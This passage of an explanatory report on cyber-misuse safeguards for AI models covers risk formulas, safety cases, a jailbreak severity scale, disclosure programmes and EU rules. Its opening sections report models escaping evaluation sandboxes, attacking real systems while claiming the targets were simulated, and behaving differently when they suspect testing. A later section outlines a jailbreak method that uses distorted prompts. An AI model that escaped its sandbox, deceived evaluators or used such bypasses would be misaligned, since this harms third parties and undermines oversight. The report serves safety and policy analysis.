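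| | OpenAI's evaluation | AISI's evaluation | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Closed, except for an internal server that fetched software packages | Open on purpose | Supposed to be closed, but open by mistake |
| Misuse safeguards | Reduced | Off | Off |
| How staff found out | Security alert, 11 days after the agents regained internet access | Security alert, after three days | Review of old transcripts |
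| What the safeguards didn't fit | An internal test without the monitoring used elsewhere, and a server shared between sandboxes | Unrestricted contact with outsiders | A connection that everyone believed was closed |

In Anthropic's case, the prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, and Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary. Anthropic tried out new monitors that review an agent's reasoning after the event, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's claim that no real people were at risk. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's incident in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in cases where, if asked directly, it said that real people would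 be harmed.

### Do newer models stay inside?

Anthropic now tests models for sandbox escape before release with an evaluation called Siren. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, explain that it gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside, such as a file or credentials. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first so that an escape does no real harm. The test has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

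Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.3% and 3.1%. The newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they mostly didn't use what they found there. For a company worried about an agent reading confidential files, the 21% to 32% figures are more relevant, because opening the file may already be the harm.

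Simple instructions from Anthropic cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. The instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. When Anthropic also added auto mode and a tool for reporting gaps, unjustified use of outside resources fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models tested. The drawbacks are small, mainly that the agent hands back some tasks unfinished. However, Anthropic also used Siren to tune auto mode, so the combination may do less well against gaps that Siren doesn't include. Because the scenarios are deliberately tempting, these percentages are not estimates of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

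The results are harder to interpret because models often suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 said so more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it thought it was being tested, its 3.1% figure is too low. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In the July incidents, Mythos 5 treated the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to go ahead.

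XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and AISI over how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better training and how much from awareness that they are being tested. In Anthropic's simulation of its own worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models took that action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results don't show what they would have done in a real setting. Until that is known, it is safer to base an agent's isolation on what it could do if it misbehaved than on how rarely it misbehaves in tests.

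### What the developers changed

OpenAI isolated its sandboxes more strictly from the internet and from one another. It now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training ran with no live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, which addresses one of the causes of the July break-in.

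Anthropic hardened its test environments, expanded its monitoring and set conditions for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default, and its staff must justify each exception.

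These restrictions make the tests less realistic. A model without internet access can't look up a newly published flaw or download a tool, so its score may understate what an attacker could do with it. Evaluators can restore some realism by copying tools and pages into the closed network, but they have to guess in advance which ones the agent will need.

### Why customers' agents need more access

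Customers usually want an agent to change something real, whereas an evaluation only has to produce a score. A coding agent has to edit the user's files, run commands and download software. Claude Code can do all of this because, as Anthropic says, a coding agent is of limited use otherwise. An agent that handles invoices needs access to the company's bank and email. Without live access, these products could not do most of the work that people bought them for.

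A list of approved sites is the usual compromise, but it allows more than it seems to. Anthropic learned from an outside report that an agent in Cowork could leak a user's files through a service on the approved list, even though the sandbox was working as designed. It now regards approving a site as permission for everything the agent can do there, including uploads. The customer also decides what to connect to the agent, and a small firm may have nobody to answer an alert within 30 minutes.

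Most customers' agents have protections that the test agents lacked, including the misuse classifiers and product instructions. Anthropic also thinks the behaviour it saw in July is unlikely where nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Vetted penetration testers come closest to the test conditions, because their agents do get such requests and run with relaxed filters. These agents have to reach their targets, but the testing firm can block every address outside the client's network, issue credentials that expire when the test ends and have a person approve any step that might take a system down.

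## Testing a safeguard against a specific risk scenario

A testing firm that blocks its agent from every address outside a client's network is guarding against one particular accident, so it can check whether the block works. "Preventing cyber misuse" is too vague to check in this way, so a developer has to replace it with a risk scenario, a specific account of who attacks what, which steps they take, how the model helps, and what harm results.

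### From a scenario to a test

The Frontier Model Forum suggests choosing risk scenarios by starting from the most severe outcomes and drawing on past attacks, expert surveys and workshops. Suppose the developer of a hosted coding assistant chooses a scenario in which an extortionist with little hacking skill and a few thousand dollars to spend breaks into small accounting firms, encrypts their files and demands a ransom. A successful attack costs the victim $1 million on average.

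The developer then looks for the step where its model helps the attacker most. For each step, it estimates the attacker's chance of success with the new model and with the best alternative, assuming the previous step succeeded. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Best alternative | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into one computer | 20% | 24% |
| Take control of the network | 10% | 25% |
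| Encrypt the files and backups | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 1% | 3% |

The attacker has to complete all three steps, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances for each step. The model adds two percentage points, mostly by helping the attacker take control of the network. If a safeguard removed the model's help with that step alone, the chance would fall to 1.2%, removing nine-tenths of the uplift. Blocking requests for ransomware would remove none of the uplift, because the attacker can get an equally good program elsewhere. The block may still be worth having, since few defenders need to write ransomware, but it shouldn't count as protection against this attacker.

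Before testing, the developer should write down how the safeguard is supposed to interrupt the attack. Here, a classifier detects requests about gaining more rights on a machine or spreading to other machines and sends them to a weaker model, and staff suspend accounts that keep sending such requests. The developer claims that in 95% of attempts, the attacker gets no more help than the best alternative would give. Testers can check whether attackers get around the safeguard by splitting up requests or opening a second account, and whether the weaker model still gives more help than that alternative.

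The testers then attack the system as deployed, with the same instructions, tools, classifiers, fallback model and account rules that customers get. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the testers extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than they do. It also recommends keeping them separate from the people who built the safeguard, who may overlook the same weaknesses in testing that they missed while building it.

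The testers should count whole attempts rather than single prompts, since a persistent attacker can keep rewording a prompt until one version gets through. If 60 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 5%, so testers need at least about 60 attempts, all of them failures, to claim that the safeguard stops 95% of attempts. The developer should also run ordinary requests from people such as the accounting firms' own IT staff, to find out how much the safeguard hinders their work.

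After estimating the remaining risk, the developer sets conditions for testing again. These should include a new model version, tool or group of users, a newly published bypass, and a rival model that becomes the best alternative. A fixed retest date is a useful backstop, but it can prove too late if AI's hacking ability grows faster than expected. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI first estimated the doubling time of this ability at eight months, and three months later revised it to 4.7 months.

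### Putting a number on the residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. For one scenario in one deployment, a simple estimate is

residual harm = *N* × *u* × (1 − *b*) × *H*.

*N* is the number of attempts in a year, *u* is the model's uplift (the added chance of success over the best alternative), *b* is the share of attempts the safeguard stops, and *H* is the harm per success.

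Suppose extortionists make 1,000 attempts a year with the coding assistant. With *u* = 0.02 and *H* = $1 million, the model adds 20 successful attacks and $20 million of harm a year without a safeguard. A safeguard that stops 95% of attempts cuts the added harm to $1 million. If someone then removes the safeguard, for example by downloading the weights and running them without a filter, the added harm returns to $20 million, although the model is no better at hacking than before.

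These figures cover only the harm the model adds. The same 1,000 attackers would have succeeded ten times with the best alternative, causing $10 million of harm that no safeguard on this model can prevent.

The best alternative also determines whether the safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose the safeguard wrongly blocks 100,000 legitimate requests a year, at an average cost of $10 each in lost time. It then costs $1 million a year and prevents $19 million of harm, so it is well worth using. If a rival publishes the weights of a nearly equal model and *u* falls to 0.0005, the original model would add only $500,000 of harm without any safeguard. The safeguard would prevent $475,000 of that harm and still cost $1 million. If the freely available model is fully equal, *u* is close to zero, and the safeguard prevents almost no harm while still producing the same false positives.

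Errors in the four inputs multiply. If *N*, *u*, (1 − *b*) and *H* are each three times higher than the developer estimated, the residual harm is $81 million instead of $1 million. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing options and identifying which input matters most than for predicting next year's losses.

### A novice extortionist and a state group

The same safeguard can give very different results against different attackers. In this hypothetical comparison, a state group uses the same model as the extortionists to try to shut down power companies.

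| | Novice extortionists | State group |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 10 |
| Added chance of success | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Share of attempts stopped | 95% | 10% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Added harm without the safeguard | $20 million | $100 million |
| Added harm with the safeguard | $1 million | $90 million |

The state group gets less uplift because it already has its own experts and tools. It can also spend months finding a bypass, or set up a company that passes an identity check. The filter works very well against the extortionists but is almost useless against the state group, so a developer that reported only the 95% would leave out most of the remaining harm. A stricter filter would mainly burden legitimate users. Helping power companies fix their systems would probably reduce the harm more, because it lowers the attackers' chance of success whichever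 model they use.

An average is also a poor guide to rare disasters. In about nine years out of ten, the state group would have no additional success, and in the other year one attack would cost $1 billion. Even the harm from ordinary attacks is uncertain. CSIS's *Who Pays?*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes the costs of cyberattacks as hard to estimate, though a single incident can cost a business millions of dollars. For espionage, a dollar figure may leave out most of the harm.

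### What the formula omits

The formula treats all attempts as equally dangerous, but the attackers who get past a safeguard are often the ones most likely to succeed afterwards. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 extortionists are beginners with an uplift of 0.01 each, and the other 100 are more skilled, with an uplift of 0.11 each. The average is still 0.02. If the safeguard stops 891 of the beginners and 59 of the skilled attackers, it still stops 95% of attempts. But the remaining harm is $4.6 million instead of $1 million, and nearly all of it comes from the 41 skilled attackers who got through.

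The filter can also fail suddenly. If someone publishes a bypass that works for everybody, *b* may fall from 95% to zero. At 1,000 attempts a year, one month without protection would add about $1.7 million of harm, more than the harm from the other eleven months combined. How quickly the developer fixes a bypass can therefore matter as much as the filter's usual accuracy.

The inputs also change as people adapt. Attackers who hear that a model works well will make more attempts, and those who run into a good filter may switch to another model or focus on a different step. Defenders may install patches faster after a wave of attacks. The formula leaves out attacks the model helps defenders prevent, so it isn't enough to determine whether releasing the model does more harm than good.

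### Published risk models

Researchers have built more detailed versions of this calculation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the non-profit SaferAI, contains the largest set. Its nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each one, the researchers multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes. Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method.

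The first step is to estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how each factor in that estimate would change if attackers had a model that could complete particular tasks in two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range. A computer simulation repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from those ranges and multiplies the values together, which produces a range of possible annual losses instead of a single figure.

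Estimated losses with late-2025 AI rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing, and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to a quirk in how the estimators expressed their uncertainty, so these results are weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, made most of the estimates. Nine human experts, of the 43 the researchers approached, assessed only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. The model assessed that scenario too, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times higher than the model's. The human experts also made mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that starting figure.

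Good data are scarce because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. In a later online discussion, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the modellers says the approach's main limitation is probably its reliance on just two tests. The models also leave out most of the ways defenders might respond. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

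The researchers leave out the effect of safeguards, which is the most important omission for anyone choosing one. They assume attackers can use the AI's full abilities, because determined attackers could still bypass the protections of the time. They suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which would play the same role as (1 − *b*). They also measure uplift against a baseline of almost no AI. A developer deciding about one more model would have to compare it with the models attackers already have.

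*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines a single scenario in more depth. In this scenario, a worm, which is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, destroys or encrypts data as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively.

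Those attacks are unusually good evidence about which step holds attackers back. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in both worms. This suggests that the attackers could already do everything else and lacked only an exploit that could take over widely used software without any action by its user.

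Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and people with strong forecasting records to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the chance without this ability. The median forecaster put it at 15%, about three times the chance without it. Both groups expected total damage to be two to five times as high with the ability as without it, but their estimates without it were already roughly ten times higher than past losses would suggest. Halstead and Righetti consider those baseline estimates implausible and put more weight on their other estimates, which imply extra damage of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

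Respondents also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk, compared with publishing the model's weights without any. The median respondents expected less risk if the developer kept the model on its own servers with refusals and protections against bypasses, or if selected defenders got the model four months before everyone else. But respondents disagreed widely about the size of both effects. They thought safeguards would mostly stop less skilled attackers, and several doubted that four months was long enough.

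Only 17 to 21 people took part in each round, and the survey began before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. The results are therefore a rough guide to the scale of the danger. They give a developer good reason to test for this kind of exploit, but they can't show whether a particular filter should stop 90% or 99% of attempts.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. In AI, a safety case can connect a test result to a release decision and show which assumptions that decision depends on.

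In the simplest kind of safety case, the developer argues that the model can't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how this would work for hacking. The developer picks an attacker, a method and a target, such as an untrained person looking for flaws in a power company's systems. It breaks the attack into tasks it can test the model on, compares the results with what a more skilled attacker could do, and lists the ways the argument might be wrong. For example, the tasks might be too unlike real attacks, or the testers might not have drawn out the model's full ability.

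Goemans and colleagues chose not to set a numerical limit on risk because they thought it would suggest more precision than anyone could achieve. They also note that an open-weight model needs a more forward-looking safety case, since its developer can't withdraw it. Two years later, developers of the strongest models can no longer argue that their models are incapable of serious harm. GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a company-sized network by itself, so its developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

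Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could make that argument for an invented AI assistant. Their model has the same basic parts as the simple formula, but it measures a safeguard by the time it costs an attacker. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they need. If an attacker would have needed *t* days with an unprotected model and spends another *E* days getting past the safeguards, then

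chance of success after *t* + *E* days with safeguards = chance after *t* days without them.

The developer combines this with an estimate of how long attackers are willing to keep trying. Suppose an attack takes 20 days with an unprotected model and the safeguards add 40. If only one in 20 attackers willing to spend 20 days would also spend 60, the safeguards stop the other 95%. A filter that attackers can eventually beat may therefore still be very useful against impatient criminals, but it would do little to stop a state group that can spend a year on the attack.

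The example also includes a promise to keep testing after release and to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a bypass that suddenly defeated all the safeguards. In the simulation, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a fix within a month would come soon enough.

That result assumes that a serious attempt takes at least two weeks. In the Argentine case that CrowdStrike described, an agent broke into a healthcare organisation within 90 minutes. A developer worried about attacks like that would need to respond within hours, and the paper leaves such fast threats as an open problem. The result also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use, which is harder to believe now that models often suspect they are being tested.

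Developers have published arguments with a similar structure. In 2025, Anthropic released a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which it requires for models above a certain level of risk. The report starts from a threat model, describes the classifiers, access controls and bug bounty, and presents test results before arguing that the safeguards together are sufficient. Arguments like this are easier to check than a general assurance, but concluding that the safeguards are sufficient still takes judgement. According to the Google DeepMind paper, testers can measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, but relating this to overall risk needs more research.

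### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over a single safeguard bypass took Fable 5, one of the world's most capable models, offline for almost three weeks. Soon after the model launched on 9 June, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The report reached the US government within days. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the security think tank CNAS, officials heard that researchers at several other companies had also bypassed the safeguards. When Anthropic didn't immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality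 in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

At first, Anthropic called the bypass potentially narrow and said it had received only "verbal evidence", while the administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

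For the outputs in Amazon's report, then, *u* was close to zero, because an attacker could have got the same help from a model that anyone could download. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the Mythos models' distinctive abilities and had only given access to routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked as part of its safety margin.

The government's concern was still reasonable. On 12 June, officials didn't have those comparisons, and the model behind Fable 5 was better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. The harmless outputs in the report couldn't show what the same technique might produce after another week of work. CNAS notes that AISI, which had also tested Fable 5, developed a bypass for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in finding that the problem was minor. If a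 bypass had opened up the model's full abilities, waiting two weeks for a careful comparison could have allowed serious harm.

The form of the response is harder to defend. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and the order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who had passed Anthropic's checks. CNAS describes milder measures, from fixing the bypass to limiting the model to people with verified identities. It recommends that the government reproduce a reported bypass, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the result. If officials had been able to do this in the first days, they would probably have learned that small models could produce the same code.

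Anthropic responded with the new classifier described earlier, which blocked the reported technique almost every time. Anthropic says CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Judged only by the outputs in Amazon's report, the new classifier did more harm than good, because it barely hindered attackers and its extra false positives wasted programmers' time. Anthropic could still justify it as a precaution against someone extending the technique, and as a compromise to get the model back online quickly.

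### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The June dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had an agreed way to judge how bad a bypass was. Anthropic responded by drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four criteria:

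| Criterion | Question | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | One technique works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | It works on the first or second try and needs little skill with AI |
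| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It is already public |

The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. The assessor can raise that level if it seems too low for the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0. The June technique would presumably have received that rating, based on Anthropic's account of it.

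Capability gain is close to *u* in the risk formula and, like *u*, falls as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw just before it became public would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same bypass would score zero today, since every scanner detects Log4Shell.

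Adding the scores is a weakness, though. In the risk formula, a very small uplift makes the whole result small, however many people make the attempt, but on the CJS scale only a gain of exactly zero does this. A well-known, easy bypass that gives attackers slightly more than existing tools could therefore score higher than an obscure one that gives them an important new ability. Assessors can raise the second score to correct it, but they aren't allowed to reduce the first.

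The scale also leaves out the deployment. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares a customer-service chatbot with an agent that can change a company's live systems. A bypass would get the same score on both, although it could do far more damage with the agent. The article draws on experience with CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities, which many organisations used to decide what to fix first. CVSS scores measured how bad a flaw could be, but not whether anyone was exploiting it or whether the affected machine was exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its deadlines for federal agencies on them.

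CNAS proposes similar criteria but would also consider whether a bypass works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended agent task. A bypass that works for an extended agent task is usually the most dangerous, because an agent can carry out much more of an attack.

Another criticism concerns who does the scoring, because the companies drafting the CJS scale also build or sell the models it covers, and a low score protects their reputation. Resilient Cyber would prefer to hand the work to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that develops software security standards and has its own scoring system for AI flaws. The author helped found that scoring project and so has a stake in the matter, but the companies' conflict of interest is real. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale and want independent experts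 to hear appeals against a developer's grading.

The CJS scale is good for deciding which reported bypass to fix first, and it would have given Anthropic and the government a common vocabulary in June. It can't replace a test of the whole scenario, because it rates a technique and doesn't account for how many people will attack, whom they will attack or how much damage a successful attack would do.

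### Component tests and whole-system tests

A developer can test each safeguard separately or attack the complete system. Component tests are cheaper and show which part is weak. They are sometimes the only practical choice, because testers whose accounts keep getting banned spend most of their time opening new ones. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest turning bans off during the test, telling testers when they would have lost an account, and adding time to their score. A separate team measures how long a banned user needs to regain access.

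Combining the results of accurate component tests can understate the residual harm. Suppose a classifier stops 90% of attempts, and account reviewers, tested on a sample of typical attacks, catch 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together stop 98%, and the extortionists' residual harm is $400,000. But the attempts that get past the classifier are probably the ones that look most like ordinary work, and reviewers may catch only 20% of those. The system then stops 92%, and the residual harm is $1.6 million, four times the estimate that treated the mistakes as unrelated.

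A whole-system test catches this kind of problem and can reveal weaknesses that don't belong to any single component. In Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, for example, every successful break happened on the weaker model that took over flagged requests. But whole-system tests are slow, and a failure doesn't always show which part to repair. It therefore makes sense to test components while building the safeguards, and to test the whole system before relying on them.

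### Outside testing

Outside testers may use methods the developer hasn't thought of. By January 2026, attackers had spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal bypass, according to CNAS. The next month, AISI published a new method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

A refusal normally doesn't show an attacker how close the attempt came to succeeding. AISI's method adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through. The attacker then uses the share that gets through as a score to improve the rest of the prompt while gradually removing the distortions. In April, AISI found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 in six hours. A test that finds no bypass can become outdated when somebody invents a better attack, even if the model and its safeguards stay the same.

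Outsiders can test only what developers let them use. In September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar US organisations had received it. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. The US testers could still provide an independent check, but AISI's record of testing earlier models suggests its absence was a real loss.

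Independent researchers have fewer opportunities. Barton-Cooper, of the research training programme MATS, and Gleave, who leads the testing group FAR.AI, say that most developers have no proper channel for reporting a bypass. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude bypasses from their programmes for reporting security flaws. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal bypass that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

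OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports of safeguard bypasses, but their programmes for biological and chemical risks require a confidentiality agreement that can prevent researchers from warning other companies with the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking doesn't require one. Anyone can report a bypass of Fable 5, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. However, Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, which may limit how much time skilled testers spend on them.

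Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them consistently and notify every affected company. Researchers could publish after companies had a limited time to make repairs. Software companies have worked with such a coordination centre since 1988. A clearinghouse could have given the government a neutral assessment of Amazon's report. It would need excellent security because it would hold a valuable collection of working bypasses.

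### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't cover every attacker or later change, so the developer also has to monitor use after release. Monitoring shows what real attackers try, which may be quite different from the scenario. But it can't directly measure *b*, because the developer can't count the attacks that the safeguard misses. If the safeguard catches 190 attempts in a year, that could have been 95% of 200 attempts or half of 380.

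A developer can check its safeguards by sending disguised test attacks through the live service without warning the people who review accounts. If the safeguards stop only 30 of 60, the developer should no longer assume that they catch 95% of real attempts. Victims and security firms can also report attacks that the developer missed, but those reports may arrive weeks later and often won't identify the model.

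Monitoring also shows whether the original figures were realistic. If extortionists make 5,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000, the residual harm rises from $1 million to $5 million, even if the filter works as well as it did in the tests. To get back to $1 million, the developer would have to stop 99% of attempts. Supporting that figure takes about 300 test attempts with none getting through, instead of 60.

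## Who must judge that a safeguard fits

It isn't always clear who must run those 300 attempts. A model may reach a hospital through its developer, a cloud company and a software firm. Each can test part of the arrangement and has some reason to think another has tested the rest.

### How the work divides

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, focuses on the developer, which knows most about how it built the model and what the model can do. Cloud companies help protect the weights from theft, and platforms that distribute models set terms of use and watch for misuse. A company that adapts a model or builds a product on it should start from the developer's information and manage the risks its own design adds. Users can report flaws and misuse.

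The table applies this division to cyber safeguards.

| Party | What it is best placed to judge | What it can't easily know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's hacking skill, and how well the safeguards work in the developer's own products | Which tools and instructions a customer will add |
| Cloud host | Whether its own filters and logs work | What the customer's product is for |
| Deployer | Who the users are, what the product can reach, and how the finished product behaves | How the developer trained the model, and which bypasses it already knows about |
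| User | Whether the owner of a system has agreed to a test | Almost anything about the safeguards |

Suppose a software firm sells hospitals an assistant that can restart their servers. The model's developer has tested the model in its own app against requests for exploits, and the cloud host has checked that its abuse filter is running. The firm reads both results and concludes that the model is safe, and the hospital buys the product because it contains a tested model. Both tests were sound, but neither covered the finished product, so nobody has checked whether someone with a stolen staff login could use the assistant to shut down the wrong servers.

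Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the problem of many hands. They argue that agents widen the gaps in what each company knows, and that making developers disclose more doesn't fully solve fragmented responsibility. That seems right for the hospital's assistant, because the developer can't disclose the results of a test it had no way to run.

A contract could close much of the gap by listing, for each safeguard, who tested it, when, and with which tools and instructions. If an entry were blank, the hospital would know what to ask about before buying the product. NIST also advises developers to tell companies further down the chain what steps those companies should take themselves.

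### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on this. It puts most duties for a model on its provider, the company that develops or commissions the model and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers have extra duties for the most advanced models, which the law describes as posing systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but those that don't follow it must show that their own method is adequate.

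Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that covers these models, every signatory must assess the risk of large-scale cyberattacks. The signatory develops risk scenarios, then tests the model with at least as much skill as the attackers in those scenarios would have, and with the tools the model will have in use. It also sets measurable risk tiers and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case someone gets around the safeguards.

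The safeguards must be appropriate and hold up well enough against bypasses and fine-tuning attacks, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A developer could therefore rely on a classifier for a hosted model, but not for one with public weights. The chapter lists filters, refusal training and staged access as examples, but doesn't require any particular safeguard. The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer has to test it.

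The developer records all this in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's argument would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if, for example, the model gets new tools or people start using the model in a materially different way. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to send an update at least every six months.

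The chapter also requires outside evaluators in most cases. Under its reporting rules, a developer must submit an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Customers get much less information than the AI Office does. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must document its model's intended uses, technical requirements and training data for companies that build on the model. The list doesn't include results from safeguard tests. Developers who follow the code publish a summary of their safety report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A deployer can therefore receive all the required documentation and still not know whether anyone has tested the safeguards when the model has access to a command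 line.

Providers' duties under these rules began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules only on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

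Deployers have fewer duties for now. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk systems to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent isn't necessarily high-risk. A company that gives a coding agent access to its servers may therefore have few duties under the Act, even though it chose what the agent can access.

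Deployers have a new way to complain to the AI Office that a model's provider has not met its obligations, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

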